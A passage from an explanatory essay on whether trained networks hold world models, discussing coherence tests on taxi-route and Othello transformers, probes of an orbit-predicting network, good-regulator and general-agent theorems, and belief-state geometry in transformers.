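The compression score at 1% differs slightly from the earlier 0.50 because this comparison used fewer samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes any network's model coherent. That is true if coherence means perfect scores, but at 0.01% this network does fairly well on both tests. Many of its compression failures therefore seem to involve turns it gives a probability between 0.01% and 1%.

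A later reanalysis, *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), traces both the compression failures and the detour failures to unusual rides on which the network loses track of its position, such as rides that are still far from the goal after a long time. The paper moved the goal farther away while keeping the initial routes fixed, which made the continuations longer. Across seven bands of distance, the compression score fell almost in step with the rise in illegal moves (a correlation of −0.957). On this account, a network with a low compression score may still have a coherent map, which it uses correctly on familiar rides but loses its place in on unusual ones. Even so, the network still handles detours badly.

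### The two Othello networks

An Othello position is also a state in a finite automaton, so Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on the two trained networks that Li and colleagues released in 2022. The compression test uses two different openings that lead to the same board.

| Othello network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
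| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With 10% of the moves replaced by random legal ones, the network trained on synthetic games finished 97% of games without an illegal move, while the one trained on championship games finished 5%. For the first network, the behavioural tests are therefore consistent with the probes and interventions, even though it computes the board with many local rules. Its performance also shows that a transformer can pass these tests, which matters for interpreting the taxi results.

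The compression score of zero for the championship network is harder to interpret. Different openings attract different players, who may play differently from the same board. Even a perfect predictor of championship games might therefore give the same move on the same board more than 1% probability after one opening and less after another. But this can't explain why a few unexpected moves led the network to make illegal ones.

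The researchers also tested language models from 2023 and 2024 on a puzzle about seating three people, where the state is the set of arrangements still possible. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about whether a further clue was allowed.

Researchers can apply the same logic to a network's activations. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) takes two prompts that lead to the same state and divides the number of neurons active on both by the number active on either. It reports averages close to 1 for a transformer that writes out its intermediate steps. But this method loses the advantage of the behavioural test, because researchers again have to choose which part of the network to examine and when a neuron counts as active.

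### Retraining as a test

A network might produce correct sequences without having knowledge that helps with other tasks. Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit. Newton's laws gave the same orbits and also covered force, mass and falling objects. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this history, called an *inductive bias probe*. Despite its name, the test doesn't read a network's activations.

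When a network sees only a few examples of a new task, its predictions for other inputs reveal which patterns it favours, known as its *inductive bias*. If a network has learned that the world consists of certain states, it should favour patterns that depend only on those states. To test this, the researchers create many small data sets in which the state determines the label and continue training a separate copy of the network on each one (*fine-tuning*). They then check whether new inputs in the same state get the same predictions and whether those in different states tend to get different ones. They don't score whether the predictions are right, since a few examples leave many possible answers.

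For example, we might label a few routes in the six-corner town 0 or 1 according to the corner they reach. If the copy has learned the label for "south, east", it should give the same label to "east, south".

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token. The transformer predicted positions in unseen solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

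Under Newton's laws, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 data sets of 100 examples each, with labels that were weighted sums of these quantities. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each data set. For comparison, they fitted simple models, which they call an oracle, that received the true state. The fine-tuned networks often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

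They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law gives its size as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on 1% of the points in our own solar system, the network predicted the remaining forces poorly. The researchers next trained it on the size of the force in 9,000 solar systems and used *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a short formula that fits some data, to describe its predictions. They ran the search on five samples:

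| Predictions | Formula found for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Oracle, all five samples | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Network, sample 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues infer that the network has no universal law and behaves as if it applied a different one to each sample. The oracle shows that their procedure can find Newton's law when the predictions follow it. But the five samples, which they call galaxies, are random draws of 1,000 points from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. A formula search on predictions with no simple pattern will fit the noise differently in each sample. So the table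 is good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the network has five laws.

### What pretraining did for Othello

Vafa and colleagues also ran this test on Othello, fine-tuning networks on small data sets in which each board had a random label of 0 or 1. They scored the results from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one. For two move sequences leading to the same board, the transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.703 and a copy with random initial weights scored 0.708. For sequences leading to different boards, the trained transformer scored 0.624 and the copy scored 0.843. By this measure, learning to predict the moves of 20 million games did not help and may have hurt.

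One reason is that the trained networks tend to group boards by their legal next moves. The transformer's score for telling two different boards apart was 0.458 when they allowed the same moves, compared with 0.625 when the moves differed. This is the same confusion as with D and E. Training on the next move directly encourages a network to separate boards that differ in their next moves, but only indirectly encourages it to separate the rest.

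But training did help with more natural tasks. The researchers fine-tuned the networks to predict whether black or white had more discs, using a much larger set of games. The trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. Knowing only the legal moves would not be enough to do this well, so the trained network must have had a useful record of the discs, as probing had shown. The random labels may be a harsh test, because a network that stores a board square by square would not necessarily learn an arbitrary yes-or-no rule about whole boards easily.

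### Did the retraining destroy what it was meant to measure?

Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to test. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this is why the orbit network seemed to know no physics. They repeated the experiment, but left the network's weights alone and trained a linear probe on the activations entering the tenth of its blocks of layers. They compared this with several other methods on 50 test sets whose physical settings differed from those in training:

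| Method of predicting the force | Average error (%) | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, frozen network | 24.5 | 0.91 |
| Probe with hidden layers, frozen network | 22.5 | 0.88 |
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 65.2 | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 45.3 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 81.5 | 0.05 |

Retraining more of the network made the force predictions worse. For Jupiter, the fully retrained network's predictions had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true forces, as if the sun repelled the planet.

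Internò and colleagues traced the damage to the deeper blocks, where the weights changed by about 10% and the activations ended up little like the originals. Among the units that changed most, the best correlation with a planet's speed or its distance from the sun fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass stayed the same. They call this erasure, which overstates a drop of 0.15. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star's mass was always 1, so a network can fit the data without a general rule.

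This explanation fits the experiment on our solar system, which has only one star. It fits the formulas in the table less well, because they came from 9,000 systems whose stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses. The repetition may also have been rougher than the original. Its listed settings include a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.001 for fine-tuning, whereas Vafa and colleagues tried values up to 0.0005 and found 0.0002 best. They also include 10,000 trajectories for training the linear probe, far more labelled data than the handful of points from our solar system.

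### How much physics did the frozen probe find?

Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the probe's predictions too. Their best formula is

F ≈ 0.1 / r² + sin(…)

where the sine term is a leftover they treat as noise. They say that this recovers the inverse-square law. However, it is the most complex of the three formulas they list, and the only one that contains 1/r². The simplest is 1 / (1/r + 1.16), which *increases* with distance. None of them includes the product of the masses.

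A correlation of 0.91 doesn't establish the exponent either. If r is spread evenly between 1 and 5, the quantities 1/r and 1/r² have a correlation of 0.98, so a probe whose output followed the wrong law could easily score above 0.90. The probe shows that something close to the force is linearly readable and that fine-tuning made it much harder to recover, but it doesn't show that the network follows Newton's law.

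The orbit comparison also lacks an untrained baseline. This is surprising because two members of the team, Internò and Klindt, also co-wrote the vision-model study that found a linear probe can read smooth quantities from random features. The raw-input baseline rules out a trivial readout from the coordinates, but it does not rule out one from an untrained transformer.

### A network that had failed to learn

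The case against fine-tuning is stronger in three simulations of gases, where the quantity of interest was internal energy. Internò and colleagues give a bound on the error of a linear probe, which has roughly this form:

probe error ≤ C₁ × (network's prediction error) + C₂ × (curvature of the law)² × (variance of the state) + a small term for the time step

If a network predicts the next state well and the law is close to linear, a linear probe should work. This follows from the bound, which assumes that the network predicts by adding an update to the current state. The bound doesn't imply that a probe must fail on a network that predicts badly, so that had to be tested by experiment.

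In a layer of turbulent gas, the best network predicted the next state fairly well, and the predictions of a linear probe on its frozen activations had a correlation of 0.83 with the energy. The formula search gave energy ≈ 1.48 × pressure, compared with the true factor of 1.5. In a simulation of a red supergiant star, the correlation was 0.91.

None of the networks learned to predict the supernova simulation well. The best had an error of 0.30, compared with 0.02 for the red supergiant. Probes on the frozen networks also did poorly. The highest correlation was about 0.2, and the network that reached it had an average error of around 140%. Fine-tuning the whole network cut the error to 18.3% (± 18.5) and raised the correlation to 0.71. The network learned the energy from the new labels during this retraining, so its fine-tuned accuracy does not show that it already represented the explosion's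 physics.

Hewitt and Liang found this problem on a smaller scale with large probes. A fully fine-tuned network is in effect a probe with as many trainable weights as the network itself. Vafa and colleagues proposed a somewhat different test, the inductive bias probe, which compares a network's patterns of prediction across many tiny data sets with those of an oracle instead of measuring accuracy on one task. A network that had learned nothing might still do badly on that comparison, so the supernova result is a good reason to distrust fine-tuned accuracy but a weaker reason to distrust the inductive bias probe.

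### Readable force and Newtonian generalisation

The two sides mostly measure different things. Internò and colleagues test whether force can be read linearly from the activations of an unaltered network. Vafa and colleagues test whether the network generalises in line with Newton's laws when it learns something new from a few examples. A network can easily have the first property without the second, so both results for the orbit network could be correct.

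If the force accounts for only a small share of the variation in the orbit network's activations, as the figures' positions did in the vision models, a probe trained on thousands of examples could still find it. Fine-tuning on a few examples tends to use whatever varies most first, so a few steps of retraining might not use the force and might disturb its encoding. This is a guess, because neither team reports the force's share of the variation.

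Which property matters depends on the claim. Fine-tuning is the wrong way to test whether the network contains accessible information about force, because a failure may come from the retraining. A frozen probe is too weak to establish that the network "has discovered" Newton's laws in a sense that would help a physicist with a new problem. Vafa and colleagues point out that many different quantities may be readable from the same activations, and a probe can't show which of them the network relies on.

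Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) give an example of this in *From Kepler to Newton*. They suspected that the input format had limited the orbit network. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random list of numbers, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe on these lists recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, a network can't work out distances, let alone forces. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves and varied how many past positions the network could see. They also added noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up.

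| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Newton's laws determine the next position from the last two, if the time step is short. When the network received only two positions, its activations gave the force almost perfectly. When it received 100, they gave the parameters of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly instead, and its predictions far into the future were more accurate. Liu and colleagues describe these as a Newtonian and a Keplerian world model. But the Keplerian network also had an R² of about 0.9 for force, so a score at that level doesn't distinguish the two. The frozen probe's correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an even lower R², at most about 0.83.

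An intervention could separate them more directly, by changing either the force or the shape of the ellipse recorded in the activations and seeing which change bends the predicted orbit in the right way. These studies of orbits didn't include such an intervention.

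## Theorems that a good regulator or a general agent must contain a model

The taxi and orbit networks did well at their training tasks, but researchers still had to test whether each contained anything like a map or a law of force. Some theorems are meant to make such tests unnecessary. According to these theorems, any system that does a certain kind of job well enough must contain a model of its surroundings, whatever its design.

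### Every good regulator

The best-known of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) wanted to reassure engineers that building a model first is not a waste of time. They also concluded that a brain, so far as it succeeds in keeping the organism alive, must learn by forming models of its environment.

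In their set-up, a system is in some state S, a regulator makes a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Regulation succeeds when the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy H(Z).

Suppose that in one state of the system, a regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes one that leads to outcome 2. Overall, outcome 1 occurs 60% of the time and outcome 2 occurs 40%, for an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the regulator made the first response more often, so that the shares became 70% and 30%, the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits. The regulator is therefore not optimal, since an optimal one always produces the same outcome in a given state. An optimal regulator might still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator always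 makes the same response in the same state, so its responses are a function of the system's states. This is all Conant and Ashby mean by calling the regulator a model of the system.

An invented example shows how little this requires. Two caretakers must keep the papers in an office from blowing about, and each can open or shut the window:

| Weather | Papers if the window is open | Papers if it is shut | Caretaker A | Caretaker B |
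|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | stay | stay | shuts it | opens it |
| Windy | blow about | stay | shuts it | shuts it |
| Stormy | blow about | stay | shuts it | shuts it |

The papers stay in place in every kind of weather with either caretaker, so the entropy of the outcomes is 0 and both caretakers are optimal. Each caretaker's action is a function of the weather, so both count as models of it. But caretaker A always does the same thing, so her actions carry 0 bits of information about the weather. If the three kinds of weather are equally common, caretaker B's actions carry 0.92 of the possible 1.58 bits. The theorem applies equally to both, so it does not even show that a good regulator contains information about the system.

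The proof also assumes that the regulator responds to the state itself, so it does not cover inferring the state from evidence. A device that receives the state and passes it on would count as a model. A regulator can also achieve low entropy without achieving the desired outcome. A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that a thermostat that holds a room steadily at 40°C can achieve the same low entropy as one that holds it at the desired 25°C.

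After considering many possible definitions of "model" and "isomorphism", Conant and Ashby acknowledged that one could make almost any assertion true by adjusting the definitions. They still thought their own definition natural enough to deserve a theorem.

### A memory for tasks not yet known

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth called the 1970 paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen on a maths paper, then repaired the theorem in stages. He first gave the regulator only an observation X, from which it has to infer S, and had it maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The *posterior*, P(S | X), is the probability of each state given the observation. If two observations give the same posterior, any response that is best for one is best for the other, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both the same way.

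Its response is therefore a function of the posterior. Wentworth stresses that this makes the regulator *equivalent* to one that first works out the posterior. This equivalence does not show that the regulator works out the posterior itself. Caretaker A still qualifies, because a constant response is a function of anything.

The main repair adds a memory. The regulator receives X and stores something about it, M. Later it receives a second input, Y, and must choose its response from M and Y alone. Y determines which of many possible tasks, or "games", the regulator faces. Call the rule that gives a response for every possible Y the regulator's plan. The argument then has three steps:

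1. Two observations with the same posterior have the same best plan, since they pose the same problem. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that the best plan is unique.
2. Suppose the games are rich enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one Y has different best responses. Different posteriors then need different plans. The plan depends on X only through M, so different posteriors also need different memories, and anyone who knows M can in principle work out the posterior.
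3. Now require M to hold as little information about X as an optimal regulator can manage with. Observations with the same posterior need the same plan, so a memory that distinguished between them would be wasteful. M and the posterior therefore determine each other exactly.

Only the third step requires M to be minimal. Without that requirement, M could be a complete copy of X, which would satisfy the second step with no processing.

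The coin of unknown bias shows the difference. Suppose every bias from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely. X is the record of ten tosses, M is what a gambler writes in a notebook before losing the record, and Y is the price of a ticket that pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. After k heads in ten tosses, the next toss lands heads with probability (k + 1)/12, which is 0.583 for six heads and 0.667 for seven. At a price of 62.5p, the gambler should buy after seven heads and refuse after six. If the price can fall between any two neighbouring probabilities, the gambler has to know the exact number of heads to always choose correctly.

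A notebook with only the number of heads holds log₂ 11, or 3.46, bits, while a copy of the whole record holds 8.45 bits on average. Both allow perfect betting, but only the shorter note is equivalent to the posterior. If the price is always 50p, a single bit recording whether heads outnumbered tails is enough. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* makes the general point that maximising expected utility requires modelling only the utility. The variety of later tasks forces the memory to hold more.

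The second step shows that M contains the information, in the same weak sense that BERT's activations contain the parts of speech. The third step adds that M contains nothing else about X. Neither step shows that M represents the information explicitly, because M matches the posterior only up to an invertible recoding, as Wentworth acknowledges. For example, an encrypted notebook would satisfy the theorem if the gambler had the key.

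The theorem does show that the regulator uses the information in M, but only because Wentworth set up the problem so that X can affect the response in no other way than through M. If we replaced one memory with the memory of an observation that has a different posterior, the regulator would follow the plan for that observation and respond differently in at least one game. An interchange intervention on M would therefore always succeed.

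Few trained networks meet these conditions. A transformer can attend to its whole input, so it has no single memory through which everything must pass. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that even the activations at the last token almost surely identify the whole prompt, so they are far from minimal. Ordinary training also doesn't directly penalize storing too much, and the sentence-inference networks kept information about tense that was useless for their task. The regulator theorem also assumes exactly optimal decisions, and it doesn't estimate how far a nearly optimal regulator's memory may differ from the posterior.

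### Questioning an agent about its world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models* (earlier titled *General agents need world models*), drop both the memory and the assumption of perfect performance. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can emerge without explicit representations, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues set out to prove that an agent competent at enough goals must learn a model. They don't accept Conant and Ashby's theorem as evidence for this, since it allows the regulator to do the same thing in every state.

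Richens and colleagues consider a world with a finite number of states, where taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, P(s′ | s, a). The agent can take at least two actions, sees the state fully, and can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. They define a *world model* as an estimate of all these transition probabilities. Li and colleagues' definition covers only the current state.

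The agent is a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal may be to reach a certain state next or eventually, or a sequence of such sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. Its *depth* n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent is competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if for every such goal

probability that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × highest probability that any agent could achieve

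The theorem is that the agent's rule then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P = 0.3, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.097 of the truth. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, gives the same accuracy if it is competent to a depth of 451. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error bound for a probability of 0.001 is 0.0067, almost seven times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent without having learned about unlikely transitions.

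The proof is a procedure for questioning the agent. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with probability 0.3 at each push. We ask it to push ten times and make the door open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot must choose between these goals in advance, say by pressing one of two buttons. If r is 2, the chance of more than two openings is 62%, so a perfect agent chooses "more than r". If r is 3, the chance of at most three openings is 65%, so it switches to "at most r". Someone who sees only the switch at 3 can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36. More pushes narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which is why δ appears in the bound.

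Finding information in the agent is more significant than finding it in BERT, whose input already determined the parts of speech. The question put to the robot contains nothing about how often the door opens, so the answer must come from the agent, which can only have it from training or design. The questioner cannot have learned the answer from labelled examples, as a probe might, because the procedure is the same for every agent and has access only to the agent's choices.

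The theorem does not show that the agent's model takes an explicit form. The agent could be a huge table listing an action for every goal and history. No entry would contain a probability, and the questioner would have to work out each probability from the point where the entries change. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, so with goals of depth 50 the procedure could take about 100,000 questions. The model is a property of the agent's choices taken together, and it need not be readable from the activations on any single input.

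Richens and colleagues say the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model for planning. A table of actions could satisfy the theorem's conditions without doing any planning.

They also prove that an agent competent only at goals it can achieve in one step need not contain a model. Its choices may be optimal and still be compatible with any transition probabilities. As with the gambler's fixed price, the task is too simple for the agent's choices to determine the probabilities.

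Real agents don't meet the competence condition for every goal, so Richens and colleagues tested the idea on imperfect ones. They generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random actions in it. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of goals at which the agents were competent. This is encouraging, but the world was tiny and the agents could see its whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that can't.

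### Belief states in a small transformer

An agent that can't see the state has to infer it, which again involves a posterior. For a system that produces a sequence of letters, the posterior over its hidden states given the letters so far is called a *belief state*. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), researchers in several fields independently arrived at this idea of the minimum information about the past needed to predict the future. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for belief states in a trained network.

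Their main example, a process called Mess3, has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. With the settings in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 at each step and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter that belongs to its new state with probability 0.85, or one of the other letters with probability 0.075 each. An ideal observer updates the belief state after every letter. The observer allows for a possible move, multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that it would emit the observed letter, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

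| Letters seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Chance that the next letter is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.674 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.756 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 | 0.348 |

Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The belief states for all possible sequences form a fractal in this triangle.

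Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next letter, giving it no information about hidden states. They then fitted a linear regression from the 64 activations at its final layer to the three probabilities of the belief state. When they plotted the regression's output in the triangle, the fractal appeared.

The pattern emerged gradually over training, so the network's design alone didn't produce it. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so it can't produce the fractal from unrelated activations. This shuffling test resembles a control task, except that the probe couldn't succeed through a shortcut such as word identity.

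Mess3 has a weakness as a test, though, because its belief state is a linear function of the next-letter probabilities. In the table, the chance that the next letter is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × the probability of state 1, apart from rounding, and the same holds for the other letters and states. Any network that predicts the next letter well must have something close to the next-letter probabilities just before its output. By Li and colleagues' definition, this belief state is not an emergent model, because a linear function can read it from the output.

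In a second process, Random-Random-XOR, different belief states can give the same next-bit prediction. The process emits two random bits and then their XOR, and repeats. Suppose an observer knows the position in the cycle and has just seen the first random bit. Whether that bit was 0 or 1, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the observer has to remember the first bit to predict the XOR, so the belief states after a 0 and after a 1 differ. The process has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-bit prediction.

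A regression on the activations of all layers of a transformer trained on this process showed the belief states, but the final layer alone did not. Distances between pairs of belief states closely matched distances between the corresponding points found in the activations (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-bit predictions explained much less (R² = 0.31). A linear reader could therefore recover distinctions from the activations that the network didn't need for its next output. Shai and colleagues' explanation is that the network can drop such distinctions by the final layer because only the next prediction remains to be made.

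This is stronger evidence than Wentworth's theorem could provide, because a transformer can look back at the earlier bits and needn't carry a belief state forward. But these experiments did not test whether overwriting the belief state changes the predictions.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes recovered belief states from six open language models with up to about 9 billion weights. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters from one of 40 hidden processes, 30 of which the researchers designed. R² at the best layer was between 0.83 and 0.99, and scores on shuffled or random belief states were very low. The researchers fitted each probe on 1,000 positions and scored it on 4,000 others. Separate scoring positions matter because the main model has 4,096 activations per layer, enough for a probe to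 fit 1,000 positions closely by chance. Splitting the sequence into separate stretches gave similar results for nearly all the processes.

Patching or steering the activations along the directions the probe had found left the predictions about as accurate as in an untouched run, while substituting an unrelated belief state made them much worse. This supports the claim that the models use the information, though they use it imperfectly. On four representative processes, the main model's predictions were about as accurate as those of a rule based on only the last 4 to 11 letters. Predictors trained directly on the activations were usually more accurate than the model itself.

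### Sufficient but not minimal

These experiments test whether a linear probe can decode the posterior. In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) also ask whether the layer retains any other information. They criticize what they call the *readout fallacy*, which is crediting a layer with representing a posterior that a strong probe could compute from a copy of the input.

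Suppose two noisy measurements of the same quantity have error variances of 1 and 3. An ideal observer weights each by its reliability. Readings of 10 and 14 then give a best estimate of

(10/1 + 14/3) / (1/1 + 1/3) = 11

with a variance of 0.75. Readings of 9 and 17 give exactly the same posterior. A layer that has replaced the readings with the posterior can't distinguish the two cases, while a layer that has only reformatted the readings can.

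Kalburge and Lengyel's *functional information bottleneck* tests this with two kinds of probe. One is trained to recover the posterior from a layer's activations, and the other to reconstruct the input from them. With a *strong* probabilistic representation, the first probe succeeds and the second fails. A *weak* one also keeps other information, but a linear probe can still recover the posterior.

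They applied the test to three tasks with known posteriors:

- In cue combination, the input is the activity of two groups of 50 simulated neurons that respond to the same hidden quantity. The strength of each group's response varies from trial to trial, as it might with the contrast of a picture, and the network has to estimate the quantity.
- In coordinate transformation, each group responds to a different quantity and the network has to estimate their sum.
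- In Kalman filtering, a recurrent network follows a changing quantity through 40 noisy measurements, and the noise level varies between trials without the network being told it.

Orhan and Ma had suggested that networks trained on such tasks come to represent posteriors. Part of their evidence was that a layer trained on two cues could be reused unchanged in a larger network with three. Kalburge and Lengyel point out that a "copycat" layer, which passes its input through unaltered, would do equally well. They therefore compared each trained network with a copycat and with a layer they had built to hold only the posterior.

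For the first two tasks, the networks gave nearly optimal estimates and the probe recovered the posterior well, but the other probe could reconstruct the input from them about as well as from the copycat. When training covered only weak responses and the test included strong ones, the networks eventually discarded input information, but they discarded the wrong part. In cue combination especially, they ended up like an observer who estimates the quantity correctly but assumes the same uncertainty on every trial.

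The recurrent network comes closest to Wentworth's set-up because it has a bottleneck, with only 13 units for 40 measurements. It discarded some information about earlier measurements, but much less than an ideal filter would. The posterior was harder to recover from it than from either comparison network, and became harder to recover as training went on. Cutting the hidden layer to 5 units did not produce a minimal code either.

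The results were little better under the weaker standard. In cue combination, a linear probe could read the posterior from the trained network, but also from the copycat. In coordinate transformation, the trained network's code was more linear than the copycat's, but the gap between linear and nonlinear probes was no smaller than in an untrained network. Kalburge and Lengyel found little sign of even a weak representation in Kalman filtering.

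These results don't contradict Wentworth's theorem, because training never imposed its conditions. The networks had to produce a single best estimate, scored by squared error, and for the first two tasks this requires only the mean of the posterior. They did not face a variety of later games that would make the posterior's width matter, and they were not penalised for keeping the input. The filtering task does reward tracking uncertainty, since the network has to weigh each new measurement against its previous estimate. The recurrent network performed this task well without a recoverable posterior, which suggests that a network can behave nearly optimally with a memory quite unlike the one the theorem requires for optimal behaviour.

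The disagreement with Shai and colleagues is partly about what counts as a representation. They never tried to reconstruct the letters from the activations, so their finding would count at most as a weak representation. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) is even more permissive. It defines a belief state as any sufficient statistic of the past, which includes a verbatim copy of the past.

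Minimality is a good test for the readout fallacy, but it is too strict as a general condition for representing something. A person who knows the best estimate of a quantity still knows it if they also remember the measurements. Kalburge and Lengyel allow for this with their weak form, and note that keeping extra information can be sensible when future tasks are uncertain. They also accept that their input probes are powerful, so the simpler circuits that read the layer may be unable to recover an input that the probes can reconstruct.

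### Is an extractable model enough?

A defender of the theorems can reply that the form and location of a model don't matter for predicting behaviour. Suppose the door opens three times in ten, and one robot plans using a stored value of that probability while another looks up its actions in a table. If they make the same choices for every goal, both act on that fact about the door, and anyone who wants to know which goals they will achieve has no reason to distinguish them.

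On this view, a "world model" is whatever one can extract from an agent's choices, so the definition, like the taxi tests, doesn't depend on a class of readers. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term is ambiguous, that even a rule for choosing actions can be seen as implicitly containing a model, and that a model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract a model of a poorly understood environment from a capable agent and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe, even without access to its weights.

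They also criticise the use of interventions to establish a world model. They argue that requiring a network to respond consistently to interventions amounts to assuming that it already has a causal model of its world, so the reasoning may be circular. That seems too harsh on the Othello experiments, because the researchers did not assume that the network would respond correctly to an impossible board, and it could have failed to do so.

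The defenders' reply works for goals and conditions that the competence assumption covers, but less well when something changes. Suppose the hinge rusts and the door now opens one time in ten. A robot that stores the probability in one place and updates it after a few failures will change its choices for every goal that involves the door. The robot with a table will go on as before until someone corrects the table entry by entry. Before the hinge rusted, the same questions would have extracted the same model from both robots, so no one could have used that model to predict the difference.

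Richens and colleagues make a related distinction between new goals and new environments. If two features of the world change at the same moment, the transition probabilities usually don't determine which one influences the other. An agent can handle new goals without knowing the direction of influence, but it needs to know it to adapt to an altered environment.

The extracted model is also guaranteed to describe the real environment only because the agent succeeds in it. An agent with a detailed but mistaken model would fail the competence condition, and an agent that has a good model but plans badly might fail it too. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that a probe might find knowledge in such an agent that their procedure misses. They offer a version of the theorem that recovers an agent's own view of the world, right or wrong, if its choices are nearly optimal by that view. But this version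 assumes that the agent has a world model.
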